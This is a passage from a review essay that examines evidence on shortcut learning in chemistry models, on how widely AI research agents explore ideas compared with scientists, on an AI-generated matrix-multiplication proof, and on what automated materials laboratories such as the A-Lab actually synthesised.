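The models lose more than half of their apparent skill when tested on new institutions, but nearly all of that loss comes from keeping identical cells and publications from appearing in both the training and test data. Han and Zhou confirmed this by keeping the test cells and the size of the training set fixed and excluding identical cells. Adding other cells from the same publication to the training set lowered the error by 0.215 points, while adding cells from the same institution lowered it by 0.106. They attribute these gains to hidden biases at each institution, but people at one institution also tend to build similar cells, so some of the gain may come from ordinary chemistry. For these solar cells, recognising the laboratory seems to matter much less than having trained on the same paper.

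Not all of the remaining skill is chemistry either, because the models' inputs included each cell's publication date, so they could still use the general rise in efficiency over time. This may also explain one of the paper's main findings, that neural networks predicted later cells better than tree-based models did. Neural networks can extend a trend, but tree-based models cannot predict efficiencies above those in their training data. Once Han and Zhou corrected each model for its average error, the two types did equally well.

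New reactions also complicate time splits. Bradshaw and colleagues trained a model on patents up to 1996, which included only one example of the Buchwald–Hartwig coupling, a reaction that dates from 1994. The model predicted the right product 5% of the time, while models trained on patents from later years exceeded 60%. The early model failed because it lacked examples, whether or not it also relied on shortcuts.

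Bradshaw and colleagues also found good evidence that models learn some real chemistry. They removed every reaction between Grignard reagents and esters from the training data. In many of these reactions the reagent adds to the molecule twice, while the other Grignard reactions in the data mostly involve a single addition. The model predicted 4.5% of the double additions correctly. When the researchers fed its first predicted product back in as a reactant, accuracy rose to 49.7%. The model had learned a chemical step that it could apply to an unfamiliar type of reaction, which would be hard to explain if it were only guessing about authors.

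### Whether a model uses the shortcut

Jablonka's test and the chemist-style study show that a shortcut is available, but not that an ordinary model uses it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites medical research that shows why this distinction matters. In that work, the internal data of clinical models often reveals a patient's age or sex, but this does not always lead to unfair predictions.

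A simple check is to remove the information a model is supposed to need. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (2026) recommends this for models that identify a molecule from its mass spectrum, a measurement of the masses of its fragments. These models choose from a list of candidates, and the correct molecule often differs from the others in ways unrelated to the spectrum. Researchers can replace every spectrum with the same value, and if the model still does well, it was not using the spectrum.

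Another test is to remove the suspected shortcut. When Han and Zhou removed the names of a solar cell's layers from a model's inputs, the error rose by 0.236 points on the random split but by only 0.026 on new institutions, too little to distinguish from zero. The model therefore used the names mostly for cells related to ones it had already seen. Han and Zhou describe a layer's name as a barcode that identifies the laboratory. But removing the names raised the error by only 0.077 on new publications, so the names may identify the publication instead.

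*Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) uses a more thorough method, training versions of a medical model whose internal data revealed a patient's age to different degrees, from hardly at all to very clearly. If the model's fairness changes consistently as age becomes easier to recover, the model is probably using age as a shortcut. A chemist could do the same with authorship and check whether hiding the author makes predictions worse for familiar laboratories but not for new ones, though nobody appears to have tried this yet.

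## How widely AI systems search for ideas, compared with scientists

A model that predicts yields or solar-cell efficiencies can narrow a search only if someone follows its predictions. AI research agents propose experiments themselves, so researchers can directly compare the range of the agents' ideas with the range of scientists' papers. Most such comparisons find that AI systems explore a narrower range of ideas. But the differences are modest, and some of them probably come from how researchers set up the comparison. No study has yet isolated the published record as the cause.

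### Ideas that start from five papers

Tang and Yang compared 219,655 AI-generated ideas in 155 research areas with scientists' papers. For each idea, they gave an agent the titles and abstracts of one paper and four related papers from the same area. They combined five language models with five frameworks, which are programs that tell a model how to draft, criticise and revise an idea. They then used one language model to extract the research question and method from every idea and human paper, to reduce the effect of differences in format.

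They used these extracts to measure breadth, the average cosine distance between ideas in the same research area. Breadth was 0.554 for the AI ideas, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for the same number of human papers the agents had started from. These averages correspond to angles of about 63.5° and 66.4° between two ideas' vectors.

Tang and Yang also measured the cosine distance between each idea and the average of its five starting papers. It was 0.322 for the AI ideas and 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five, or about 47° and 54°. The results varied by framework:

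| Framework | How it produces an idea | Breadth (human papers: 0.599) | Distance from starting papers (human papers: 0.410) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Makes one request to the model | 0.546 | 0.265 |
| AIScientist | Has the model revise its idea over five rounds | 0.548 | 0.320 |
| ResearchAgent | Plans the problem, method and experiment in turn | 0.570 | 0.313 |
| Agent Laboratory | Has a "postdoc" and a "PhD student" discuss a plan | 0.541 | 0.382 |
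| Co-Scientist | Ranks competing hypotheses in a tournament | 0.563 | 0.328 |

### Whether the comparison is fair

Starting from five papers makes an agent's ideas look narrower even if the agent is as inventive as a scientist. Suppose every idea an agent produced were exactly the average of its five papers. Averaging cancels much of what is distinctive about each paper, so the ideas would be closer together than the papers are. Their breadth would be about 0.23 if papers in the same set were no more alike than other papers in their area, and about 0.41 if they were more alike, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. The agents' 0.554 is much closer to the human figure than to either of these, so the agents added a good deal of variety. But even a slight pull toward the average could account for some of the gap between agents and scientists.

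The distance measure has a bigger problem. It uses the average of all five starting papers, but a later human paper had to cite only one of them. Suppose that any two of the five have a cosine similarity of 0.5. An AI idea with a similarity of 0.55 to all five would be at a distance of 0.29 from their average. A human paper with a similarity of 0.6 to the one it cites and 0.4 to the other four would be at a distance of 0.43. The human paper would count as more exploratory even though it is closer to the paper it cites than the AI idea is to any of the five.

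A fairer test would give scientists the same five abstracts and ask them for an idea. Tang and Yang could also have repeated the analysis with only the later papers that cite several of the five. Either change might shrink the gap in distance considerably.

Model size does not seem to explain the results. Four of the five were open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had the narrowest ideas, with a breadth of 0.518 against 0.585 for the matching human papers. However, it produced only about 1% of the ideas, all of them from papers published in 2022.

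The instructions probably matter more. Agent Laboratory's instructions call for something "unlike anything seen before", and its ideas came within 0.028 of the human papers' distance. Its agents must also name the machine-learning models they will use, whatever the field. A plan to study parasites or forest governance with machine learning may be far from the starting papers but close to every other machine-learning plan. That would fit the long distance and low breadth of Agent Laboratory's ideas. ResearchAgent's instructions, by contrast, require the model to keep the first paper as the "focal point", so its ideas unsurprisingly stayed nearby.

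Tang and Yang argue that literature search moves ideas away from the starting papers, because the zero-shot framework, which could not search, produced the ideas closest to those papers. But Agent Laboratory produced the ideas furthest from them, and the detailed procedure Tang and Yang give for it includes no search step. The instructions or the dialogue may therefore explain more of the difference.

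Two of the paper's other measures provide little evidence about exploration because they reward popularity. An agent that deliberately worked on neglected topics would score badly on both. The agents' ideas covered 28.5% of the most common keywords in the following year's papers, compared with 36.5% for later human papers. The agents' ideas also resembled papers with fewer citations. If anything, these results are evidence against the idea that agents simply pursue the most-cited work.

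Only 10.5% of the AI ideas addressed a research question that was absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% used a new method. Tang and Yang do not give the same figures for scientists, who also spend much of their time applying new methods to old questions. Still, the result suggests that the choice of starting papers largely determines the AI's research questions.

### Hypotheses about scientists' own puzzles

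Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had models work on the same puzzles as scientists to avoid the problem of different starting points. They used a language model to extract the central puzzle, the background and the scientists' hypotheses from each of 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They then gave 26 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, only the puzzle and background and asked for hypotheses.

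Nineteen of the models were chat models, and their hypotheses for the same paper were very similar. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, produced more varied hypotheses. These differed from the chat models' hypotheses, from the scientists' and from one another. Four of the five reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the comparison is weaker evidence about those from other companies, although Bao and colleagues found no sign that models from the same company produce more similar hypotheses. They could not determine whether the reasoning models' hypotheses varied more or less than the scientists'. The study's support for the common claim that AI ideas are narrower than human ones therefore comes from chat models that developers have since replaced.

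The models differed more consistently from scientists in how often they proposed null hypotheses, which predict that something will have no effect. Scientists seldom propose them, and all 26 models did so even less often. The two models that could search the web did no better than the rest. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the literature, which contains few null results for models to learn from or find by searching.

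This explanation is plausible, but the instructions may also be responsible. They specified "publishable" hypotheses, and journals rarely publish null results, so a model might reasonably leave them out. The puzzles also often assumed an effect. One example that Bao and colleagues used to guide the extraction was how androgen levels influence stomach disease, which discourages the hypothesis that they have no influence. An easy check would be to remove the word "publishable" and ask whether there is an effect.

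The researchers also sent authors five AI-generated hypotheses each about their own papers. Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part and returned 25,139 sets of ratings. They preferred ideas that resembled their own. Authors were about 0.13 points more willing to adopt an idea for each 0.1 increase in its cosine similarity to their own hypothesis, even after accounting for their ratings of its novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. An extra point for novelty had about the same effect, while an extra point for probability added 0.31 points. Authors also rated ideas like their own as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel.

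Some of this preference may be sensible, since authors know their own hypotheses well and may have good evidence for them. But models trained on such ratings will learn to favour ideas the raters have already had.

### Twelve models reading the same paper

Bisht and colleagues tested whether scientists can get more varied ideas by consulting several models. They gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI the full text of 50 papers on AI for materials science and 52 papers from the journal PLOS Biology. Each model proposed a new hypothesis for each paper ten separate times.

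The table gives the average cosine similarity between pairs of hypotheses, where a higher number means the hypotheses are more alike. It also gives the Vendi score, the effective number of distinct ideas in a set of ten.

| Comparison | Materials papers | Biology papers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, same model and same paper | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity, different companies' models and same paper | 0.64 | 0.69 |
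| Similarity, different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Distinct ideas in ten from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Distinct ideas in ten from ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Distinct ideas in ten about ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Asking ten models instead of one model ten times yielded only about 20 to 25% more distinct ideas. Reading ten different papers would help far more. The similarities are not directly comparable with Tang and Yang's figures, because the two studies used different embedding models and Tang and Yang compared ideas across whole research areas.

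The experiment had no human comparison, and ten scientists who read the same paper might also converge on similar hypotheses. The instructions made convergence more likely because they asked for a hypothesis grounded in a gap or open question that the paper identifies, and most papers identify only a few. Each request was also separate, so the model had no access to its earlier suggestions. The experiment measured how often the same idea comes up first. Asking for ten different hypotheses at once would better measure a model's range.

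The models did vary their answers when the task called for it. In a second task, they had to identify the hypothesis a paper had tested from a summary of its experiments. The similarity between answers from different companies' models was 0.77 for the materials papers and 0.81 for the biology papers, compared with 0.64 and 0.69 when they proposed new hypotheses.

### Range in the published literature

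If AI systems narrow scientists' choices, the effect might eventually appear in what scientists publish. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for this effect in 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. A classifier identified 310,957 of them, or 0.75%, as using AI. The researchers repeatedly drew batches of papers, turned them into vectors and measured the diameter of the space each batch covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of their sub-fields.

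Most of this work has little to do with AI research agents. The most common techniques included support vector machines and other older statistical methods, neural networks for images, and language models. In these papers, people chose the questions and used AI mainly to analyse data.

Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cover a smaller range of topics than other papers. This is not enough to support the claim in their abstract that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics that scientists study. Papers that share any method probably resemble one another, so papers that use X-ray crystallography might also cover a smaller range than the rest of chemistry. And AI papers reduce the range of science as a whole only if scientists give up other topics to write them. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

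The clustering is likely due to the availability of data. AI papers were concentrated in areas with plenty of it, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority had almost no relation to AI use. Gaps in the record can therefore narrow a search in a separate way, because a scientist may know that a neglected problem is interesting and still avoid it for lack of data to train a model on.

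Bao and colleagues looked for more recent changes in 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts with no null claims had been falling, but it rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, with a larger rise in medicine, where AI use is more common. The range of topics in medicine expanded and then contracted.

These are correlations across years and between two fields. Other things changed at about the same time, including the amount of research on COVID-19. Language models could also have changed the abstracts without changing the research, for instance by cutting the sentence about what did not work when authors used them to shorten a draft. A better test would compare papers by authors who did and did not use a language model, and check the full text for null results. The paper also includes a simulation in which heavy AI use reduces what a field learns,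 but the simulation assumes that AI suppresses null results, so it cannot show that AI does suppress them.

### The record, preference training and the prompt

Models may converge because they learned from the same literature, because developers trained them on similar preferences, or because researchers gave them similar instructions. The usual form of preference training starts with people comparing pairs of answers. A second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then adjust the language model to earn higher predicted scores without drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard version, the ideal result is:

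new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

The constant β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a model proposes a familiar material 60% of the time and an unfamiliar one 40% of the time, and the familiar one scores one point higher. With β at 0.5, training raises the familiar material's share to 92%. If the literature had been balanced and the model had started at 50%, the share would still rise to 88%. If the two materials scored the same, the shares would stay at 60% and 40%.

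In this made-up example, the raters' taste narrows the search much more than the literature does. With a larger β or a smaller difference in scores, the literature would matter more.

Bisht and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues, which found that preference training measurably reduces the diversity of a model's answers. That study did not test scientific hypotheses, so it does not show how much preference training narrows a search for new materials. Bisht and colleagues also argue that agents which criticise and rank ideas cannot undo the loss, because they only choose among ideas the model has already produced. That is true of ranking alone, but Tang and Yang's frameworks also had models revise their ideas. The average distance from the starting papers ranged from 0.265 to 0.382 across frameworks using the same models.

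That comparison is the best evidence that instructions and procedures matter, although the frameworks differ in too many ways to say which instruction caused the difference. The causes are harder to separate in the other studies. The reasoning models Bao and colleagues tested differed from the chat models in their training as well as in how they answered. The 12 models in the convergence experiment had all learned from much the same literature, and their developers had further trained them all to give answers people like. Hao and colleagues studied what people published, which also depends on funding, careers and the available data.

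Better experiments would change one thing at a time:

- To measure the effect of preference training, researchers could give the same request to a model from before and after that training. Developers of open models often release both versions. The earlier version may not follow instructions well, so the request would have to be written as a document for it to continue.
- To measure the effect of the record, they could train two copies of a model on different versions of the literature, such as one with its usual shortage of null results and one with more of them, and then give both copies the same preference training. This would cost much more.
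- To measure the effect of the prompt, they could keep the model fixed and change a single instruction.

Until someone does this, the narrow range of AI ideas could reflect a strong effect of the scientific record, or it could come mostly from preference training and prompts.

### A proof that went against expectations

Mathematics provides the strongest counterexample to the claim that AI systems cannot search beyond what the literature expects. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square grids of numbers) the usual way takes about n³ operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n to which the number of operations can be reduced for very large matrices. It cannot be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries to write down. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described an exponent of 2 as the goal that mathematicians were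 slowly approaching.

In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, or 2.25, so no method can achieve a lower one. OpenAI's method for reaching 9/4 came earlier, and by late October Amir Shpilka had written an independent account of it, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. An exponent above 2 contradicts a long-standing conjecture that multiplying matrices can be almost as fast as writing down their entries. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes this conjecture. For matrices with 10,000 rows, an exponent of 2 means 100 million steps and an exponent of 2.25 means a billion, ignoring constant factors.

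An AI system that could only repeat the consensus would have kept looking for a way to reach 2. The second half of the result is also a negative claim, that something cannot be done. It is loosely similar to a null hypothesis, which the models tested by Bao and colleagues rarely proposed.

The proof is still consistent with the studies of average breadth. A system can produce mostly similar ideas and still find an extraordinary one, and a list of solved problems leaves out the attempts that failed. The system also found its unexpected answer to an existing question, which Maier describes as central to its field for more than fifty years. This fits Tang and Yang's finding that AI ideas usually keep the question and change the method.

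Mathematics was also the one field in which Tang and Yang's agents proposed ideas as varied as those in the human papers. The agents' ideas scored 0.008 higher on breadth, too small a difference to mean much, but they stayed closer to their starting papers than the human papers did. Proof checking cannot explain this result, because the agents only proposed ideas and did not try to prove them.

### Why exact checking helps

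Bisht and colleagues limit their criticism of AI scientists to the natural sciences, because in mathematics a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step, can accept a proof or return a detailed error within seconds. OpenAI wrote its matrix proof for a proof assistant called Lean, so outsiders could check it mechanically. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof and ran it through two separate checkers, and both accepted it (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

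This kind of checking can help a search go beyond the published record because unlikely ideas take little time to try. Suppose a model has learned from the literature to propose a certain step only once in 10,000 attempts. About 30,000 attempts would give it a 95% chance of proposing the step at least once. If each check takes five seconds, one computer can finish in under two days. The robot that Berend Smit's team used to make porous crystals ran about 30 reactions a day, so the same number of attempts would take it nearly three years. A laboratory working at that speed has to choose its experiments in advance, and it will usually rely on precedent.

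Automatic checking also removes the need to judge ideas by taste. A proof assistant can verify a valid proof however unusual it is, while a person judging an untested research plan has little to go on except what has worked before. Developers can use the checker's result as the score in training, which makes a model more likely to propose steps that work even if they are rare in the literature. A system that tries thousands of proofs also builds a record of what does not work, which chemists' papers seldom provide.

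Checking cannot find the right idea if the model never proposes it. It also does not determine which question to study, and some of the most valuable research begins with a question that nobody has thought to ask.

Laboratory science has no way to check ideas that is both fast and exact. Bisht and colleagues point out that a synthesis attempt can take months and that its result still needs interpretation. Even a successful measurement can mislead. In a solid battery electrolyte, for example, a researcher has to separate the movement of ions through the material itself from the effects of grain boundaries and electrical contacts.

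Bisht and colleagues recommend using simulations to train AI scientists. Simulations are much faster than experiments, but calculating a material's stability can still take hours and gives only an approximate answer. In the project on new sulfides and selenides that Sun and David cite, calculations had predicted that most of the compounds would be stable, but no sulfide formed. An agent trained with such calculations could avoid chemists' habits but learn the calculations' mistakes.

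## Automated materials laboratories: what they searched and what they made

Robots have tested some calculated predictions by trying to make the materials. The best-known example is the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Berkeley, which got most of its successes from recipes modelled on the literature. Chemists' habits so far helped it, although critics concluded that none of its products was new to science. The publications from this and similar laboratories are case reports that describe what one system did, usually without comparing it with an alternative on the same problem. None demonstrates exploration collapse in a real laboratory.

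### How the A-Lab chose targets and recipes

In 2023 the A-Lab was a self-driving laboratory rather than an AI research agent, because its planning software consisted of narrower models trained on recipes. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*) chose its targets by searching the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal structures, for compounds missing from the main database of experimental structures. Each had to lie on the convex hull or within 10 meV per atom of it. A compound on the hull has less energy than any mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition, so it should not break down into them.

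The researchers then excluded materials containing radioactive, toxic or very rare elements, materials that are awkward to handle (such as sulfides), and any composition that already appeared in the text-mined recipes or a standard handbook. That left 432 candidates. Calculations suggested that 146 of these would survive in air, and the researchers kept 57 whose ingredients they could easily get.

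For each target, the software proposed up to five recipes based on the text-mined collection that Sun and David later audited. It began with the most common ingredients in the collection, then used ingredients from recipes for the known materials that a model ranked as most similar to the target. Another model trained on published recipes set the temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and took an X-ray pattern of the product.

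If none of these recipes turned more than half of the sample into the target, the A-Lab switched to active learning, in which software uses the results so far to choose the next experiment. Its optimizer followed a rule similar to the one in the Samsung experiments, favouring ingredients that leave more energy for the final step.

### What the A-Lab made

The A-Lab ran for 17 days, with these results:

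| Outcome | Targets |
|---|---|
| Made with a literature-based recipe | 30 |
| Made only after active learning | 6 |
| Inconclusive | 4 |
| Not made | 17 |

These figures correct the original paper's report of 41 successes from 58 targets. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) reclassified four of the successes as inconclusive and dropped another compound because the training data had included it by mistake.

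The A-Lab made most of its target materials, but only 30% of the 353 recipes it tried produced their target. Active learning improved the yield of nine targets, including the six for which the literature-based recipes had produced none.

The researchers attribute 11 of the 17 failures to slow reactions. Longer heating or a second round of grinding might have helped, but the optimizer could not choose either. When people reground some of the failed samples and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed.

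### Whether the products were new

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the X-ray patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Their main objection concerns disorder, in which two similar elements share the same positions in a crystal at random. Disorder is common in real crystals, but the Materials Project's calculations give each element its own positions. A predicted compound may therefore be an ordered version of a known disordered one, in which case it is new only if its atoms really are ordered.

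Leeman and colleagues found no evidence of the predicted order in 24 of the 36 products that the A-Lab had classed as full successes. They judged the match between model and measurement to be very poor for 18, and found that three were already in the database of experimental structures. (It is a coincidence that the corrected paper also has 36 successes. The earlier 36 included the two that people had helped to make and left out products that made up less than half of their sample.)

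Five of the disputed products contained lead, antimony and a third metal. Chemists had described the disordered versions of these compounds in 1985 and 1986. In one of the five, the third metal was tin. Tin and antimony atoms have almost the same number of electrons, so they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the A-Lab's measurements could hardly have shown whether the tin and antimony were ordered.

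According to Chemistry World, Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data that he argued confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. In the correction of January 2026, the team explained that "novel" had meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. They had also reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 products, and outside reviewers had checked this work.

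In their correction, Szymanski and colleagues answer the charge of misidentification better than the charge of rediscovery. They now state that they count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, and that earlier papers had reported the same or closely related compositions for many targets. Both sides could therefore be right about most of the products, which the robots made but chemists had made before. The two analyses still conflict over any product that Leeman and colleagues consider a mixture of other known compounds, unless it is one of the four now classed as inconclusive.

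### Whether the literature helped or misled the A-Lab

Literature-based recipes made 30 of the 57 targets, which is evidence against the simple view that chemists' habits mislead the machines that learn from them. Copying the ingredients used to make a similar material was often a good first guess, and it worked better when the two materials were more alike.

But these targets suited the recipes. The researchers had kept to oxides, phosphates and other materials that are easy to handle, and oxides dominate the text-mined collection. If Leeman and colleagues are right, many targets were also known materials that were not identified as such in the databases, so recipes for their close relatives should have worked well. The results are little evidence of how well the same recipes would work for sulfides or an unfamiliar type of compound.

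Gaps in the record help explain the rediscoveries. The text-mined recipes came only from papers published after 2000, so they could not have included the lead antimony oxides of the 1980s. According to Leeman and colleagues, the Materials Project contains no disordered compounds. The missing data made old materials look unexplored, rather than leading the A-Lab to repeat popular experiments.

The literature-based recipes went first, on all 57 targets, and succeeded on 30. Leaving aside the four inconclusive cases, active learning was used only on the 23 targets where those recipes had failed, and it succeeded on 6 of them (26%). These counts don't show that the literature was five times as useful, because nobody knows how active learning would have done on the easier targets.

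People's preferences also limited the active learning. The A-Lab used only simple ingredients that are stable in air, and the researchers acknowledge that this sometimes forced it to use routes with very stable intermediates, which leave little energy to drive the last step. Chemists gave a similar reason for avoiding barium peroxide when making YBCO, although it turned out to work very well.

The researchers could have tested whether the habitual choice of ingredients helped or hurt by first trying to make a random half of the targets from feasible but seldom-used ingredients. This would have taken only a few hundred more experiments, or another two or three weeks in the A-Lab.

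### GNoME, MatterGen and the supply of candidates

Large computational searches can propose far more materials than any robot can make. Google DeepMind's GNoME project predicted up to 2.2 million new stable crystals. It generated many of its candidates by substituting elements in known crystals, so the existing record shaped the search. Leeman and colleagues examined a small fraction of the predictions and saw the same problem with disorder as in the A-Lab's targets. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a broader critique by Cheetham and Seshadri, who found little evidence that the candidates were at once novel, credible and useful. Meeting all three criteria is a demanding standard, and a compound without an obvious use could still be scientifically interesting.

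Microsoft's MatterGen is a generative model that learns from a large set of crystals and then produces new structures. Microsoft demonstrated it with a tantalum chromium oxide, TaCr₂O₆. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) argues that this compound came from the model's training data, and that the supposedly new ordered material was a known disordered one. Chemists had made the disordered form in 1971, according to *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026). This is a clear case of a model reproducing a known material when its developers wanted a new one, but one compound is not enough to tell how often that happens.

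*From prediction to realization* reports that AI had predicted millions of stable structures and that chemists had made hundreds of them. The gap exists mostly because synthesis is slow, and nobody has tried to make the great majority.

Di Gianluca and colleagues tested such predictions by trying to make 34 three-element compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly so. Only three were new and formed in a predicted structure. Another ten formed disordered versions of the predicted structure, and 11 separated into mixtures of other compounds. The researchers had tried to screen out known materials, but a later literature search showed that chemists had already reported three of the 34. The team used only arc melting, in which an electric arc melts the ingredients together, so a gentler method might produce some of the compounds that failed to form.

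A quick check would have caught many of the disordered cases. An existing model estimates from a compound's formula alone how likely its elements are to share positions. It gave a probability above 50% for nine of the ten compounds that formed disordered versions, and 20% or less for the three new compounds.

Some searches do much better. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, Gautier and colleagues tried to make 16 predicted compounds and made 15, all with previously unreported compositions. They searched a single family of three-element compounds, and Di Gianluca and colleagues suggest that they succeeded because chemists have a good sense of which compounds in that family are stable. Yet 400 of the family's 483 possible members had never been reported, so an agent that stays within familiar chemistry may still have plenty of untried compounds to explore.

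### Language models against chemists

In 2026 several groups reported on language models that plan materials experiments. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (Bassen, Bunstine and colleagues, 2026) is unusual because it compares a model with human chemists. For each target, a chemist and a language model each wrote a recipe, and the researchers carried out every recipe twice. In the first round, the chemists' recipes for known materials worked 83% of the time and the model's worked 75% of the time. For materials that nobody had reported, the chemists' recipes worked 17% of the time and the model's 22%. The standard errors are 8 to 10 percentage points, so neither difference is strong evidence that one wrote better recipes than the other.

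The study compares recipes, not choices of what to make. The researchers picked every target from one well-studied family, the Ruddlesden–Popper compounds, which are layered relatives of perovskites. They counted a trial on an unreported target as a success if it produced any new substance, even an unintended one.

For barium cerium oxide, the chemist and the model both chose barium carbonate and cerium oxide, and both recipes worked. For a lanthanum nickel oxide, LaNiO₃, the model proposed a conventional reaction between solids, which failed, while the chemist succeeded with a recently developed method that uses a molten solvent. This single example is consistent with the model relying on older and more common procedures.

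The study produced its most original compound, Ba₃PtO₅, by accident. A chemist had planned to grow crystals of a barium terbium oxide in a platinum crucible, but the barium carbonate reacted with the crucible and formed Ba₃PtO₅, which has a new type of structure. A platinum compound was not the target of either the chemist or the model. A laboratory that records only whether it made its target could miss discoveries that depend on noticing what went wrong.

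### A language model in charge of a laboratory

In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) gave AI research agents control over most of a 53-day project. They built a version of the A-Lab inside a sealed glovebox so that it could handle materials that air would ruin. The agents, which were based on GPT-5, looked for lithium chlorides that conduct lithium ions well. People designed the first 77 of the 352 samples and 12 later ones, and the agents designed the other 263.

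People also defined the search. Every sample had to follow one general formula, use metals from a list of 19, and be meant to form a crystal structure called spinel. The agents had considerable freedom within those limits. The samples covered 124 of the 171 possible pairs of metals, or 72%, including the pairs that people had tried.

Fei and colleagues describe this coverage as broad but give no baseline. If each of the 352 samples had combined just two metals drawn at random, the project would have covered about 87% of the pairs, and samples with three or more metals would have covered even more. The actual search was narrower than a random one. It concentrated on iron or manganese combined with metals such as yttrium and zirconium. These combinations also conducted better on average, so the focus was reasonable for a project meant to find a good conductor. But 47 pairs remained untried,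 and nobody knows whether any would have conducted better.

The researchers counted a sample as a hit if it conducted well and consisted mostly of spinel. The hit rate rose from 1.33% (one hit) in the agents' first 75 samples to 5.33% (four hits) in their last 75, but a difference that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. None of the first 77 samples designed by people was a hit, but that set was partly a test of the equipment, and the agents could learn from its results.

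A human rule of thumb also restricted the agents. Those that looked for patterns across samples could choose only the ingredients and their proportions. Software set the heating temperature at three-quarters of the ingredients' average melting point, a variant of Tammann's rule. Only the agent that investigated odd results could change the temperature. After a mixture containing manganese and scandium was heated at 450 °C and conducted poorly, that agent identified an incomplete reaction as a possible cause. It raised the temperature in steps to 550 °C, and a closely related mixture became one of the best conductors in the project. Without that agent, the laboratory might have dismissed a good material because it had been heated at the wrong temperature.

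Over the whole project, 19.6% of the claims in the agents' written justifications drew on outside knowledge, and the share fell from batch to batch as their own data accumulated. This is encouraging, but a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. An agent can cite the laboratory's data for a choice it would have made anyway, based on what it had read about similar materials.

### Changing what an agent can look up

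Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026), in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, came closer to testing the effect of the published record, because they kept the model the same and changed the information it could use. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 for a cheap, non-toxic material for solar cells that nobody had yet tried in a cell:

| What the agent could use | Its proposal | Earlier work on the compound |
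|---|---|---|
| Web search only | Ba₃Zr₂S₇ | Crystals grown in 2019; conflicting reports of its band gap |
| A large database of calculations, predictive models and the literature | KCuZrS₃ | Made in 1992; no measured band gap found |
| All of these, plus calculated reactions and written advice | Sr₂ZnP₂ | Made once, in 2011; no measured band gap found |

All three compounds were already known, but the calculations led the agent to more obscure ones. When the researchers asked the agent further questions and let it use all the tools, it proposed two compounds, Ba₄ZrS₆ and Sr₂ZrCu₂S₅, for which it found no published report. This suggests that an agent stays close to the literature partly because it has nothing else to check its ideas against. But each answer came from a single run, and the agent might have named a different compound in a second run with the same tools.

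The researchers did not try to make either unreported compound. The first may not exist, because the calculated energy difference favouring it over a known alternative is only 18 meV per atom, less than the typical error of 83 meV per atom for sulfides. A more accurate calculation showed that the second would make a poor solar cell.

Calculations did not replace chemists' experience either. When Pires and colleagues ranked possible reactions by the energy they release, the ranking did worse than chance at identifying the ingredients chemists had used. The most energetic reactions tend to involve reactive metals, carbides or peroxides, which the researchers say nobody handles in air. They therefore used the language model to assess from precedent which routes are practical. Relying on precedent is usually sensible, but a model that had learned to avoid such ingredients would probably also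 reject barium peroxide for YBCO.

Few experiments have let agents choose the question. In *Socratic agents for autonomous scientific discovery in high-dimensional physical systems*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe that in many demonstrations people set the goal, the possible actions and the measure of success in advance. In one experiment, they gave their agents an optical instrument and asked only what else it could do. The agents proposed identifying objects from scattered light that normally spoils the image, and the method recognised handwritten digits with 77% accuracy. Nobody appears to have reported a comparably open test in a materials laboratory.

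### Looking for exploration collapse

These case reports give little information about the feasible options that went untried. The A-Lab's designers reported how many targets they screened out, but not how many usable combinations of ingredients the software never considered. Fei and colleagues' results show how many metal pairs went untried, but not whether any would have worked. Only Bassen and colleagues compared an agent's recipes with other recipes for the same targets, and people had chosen those targets.

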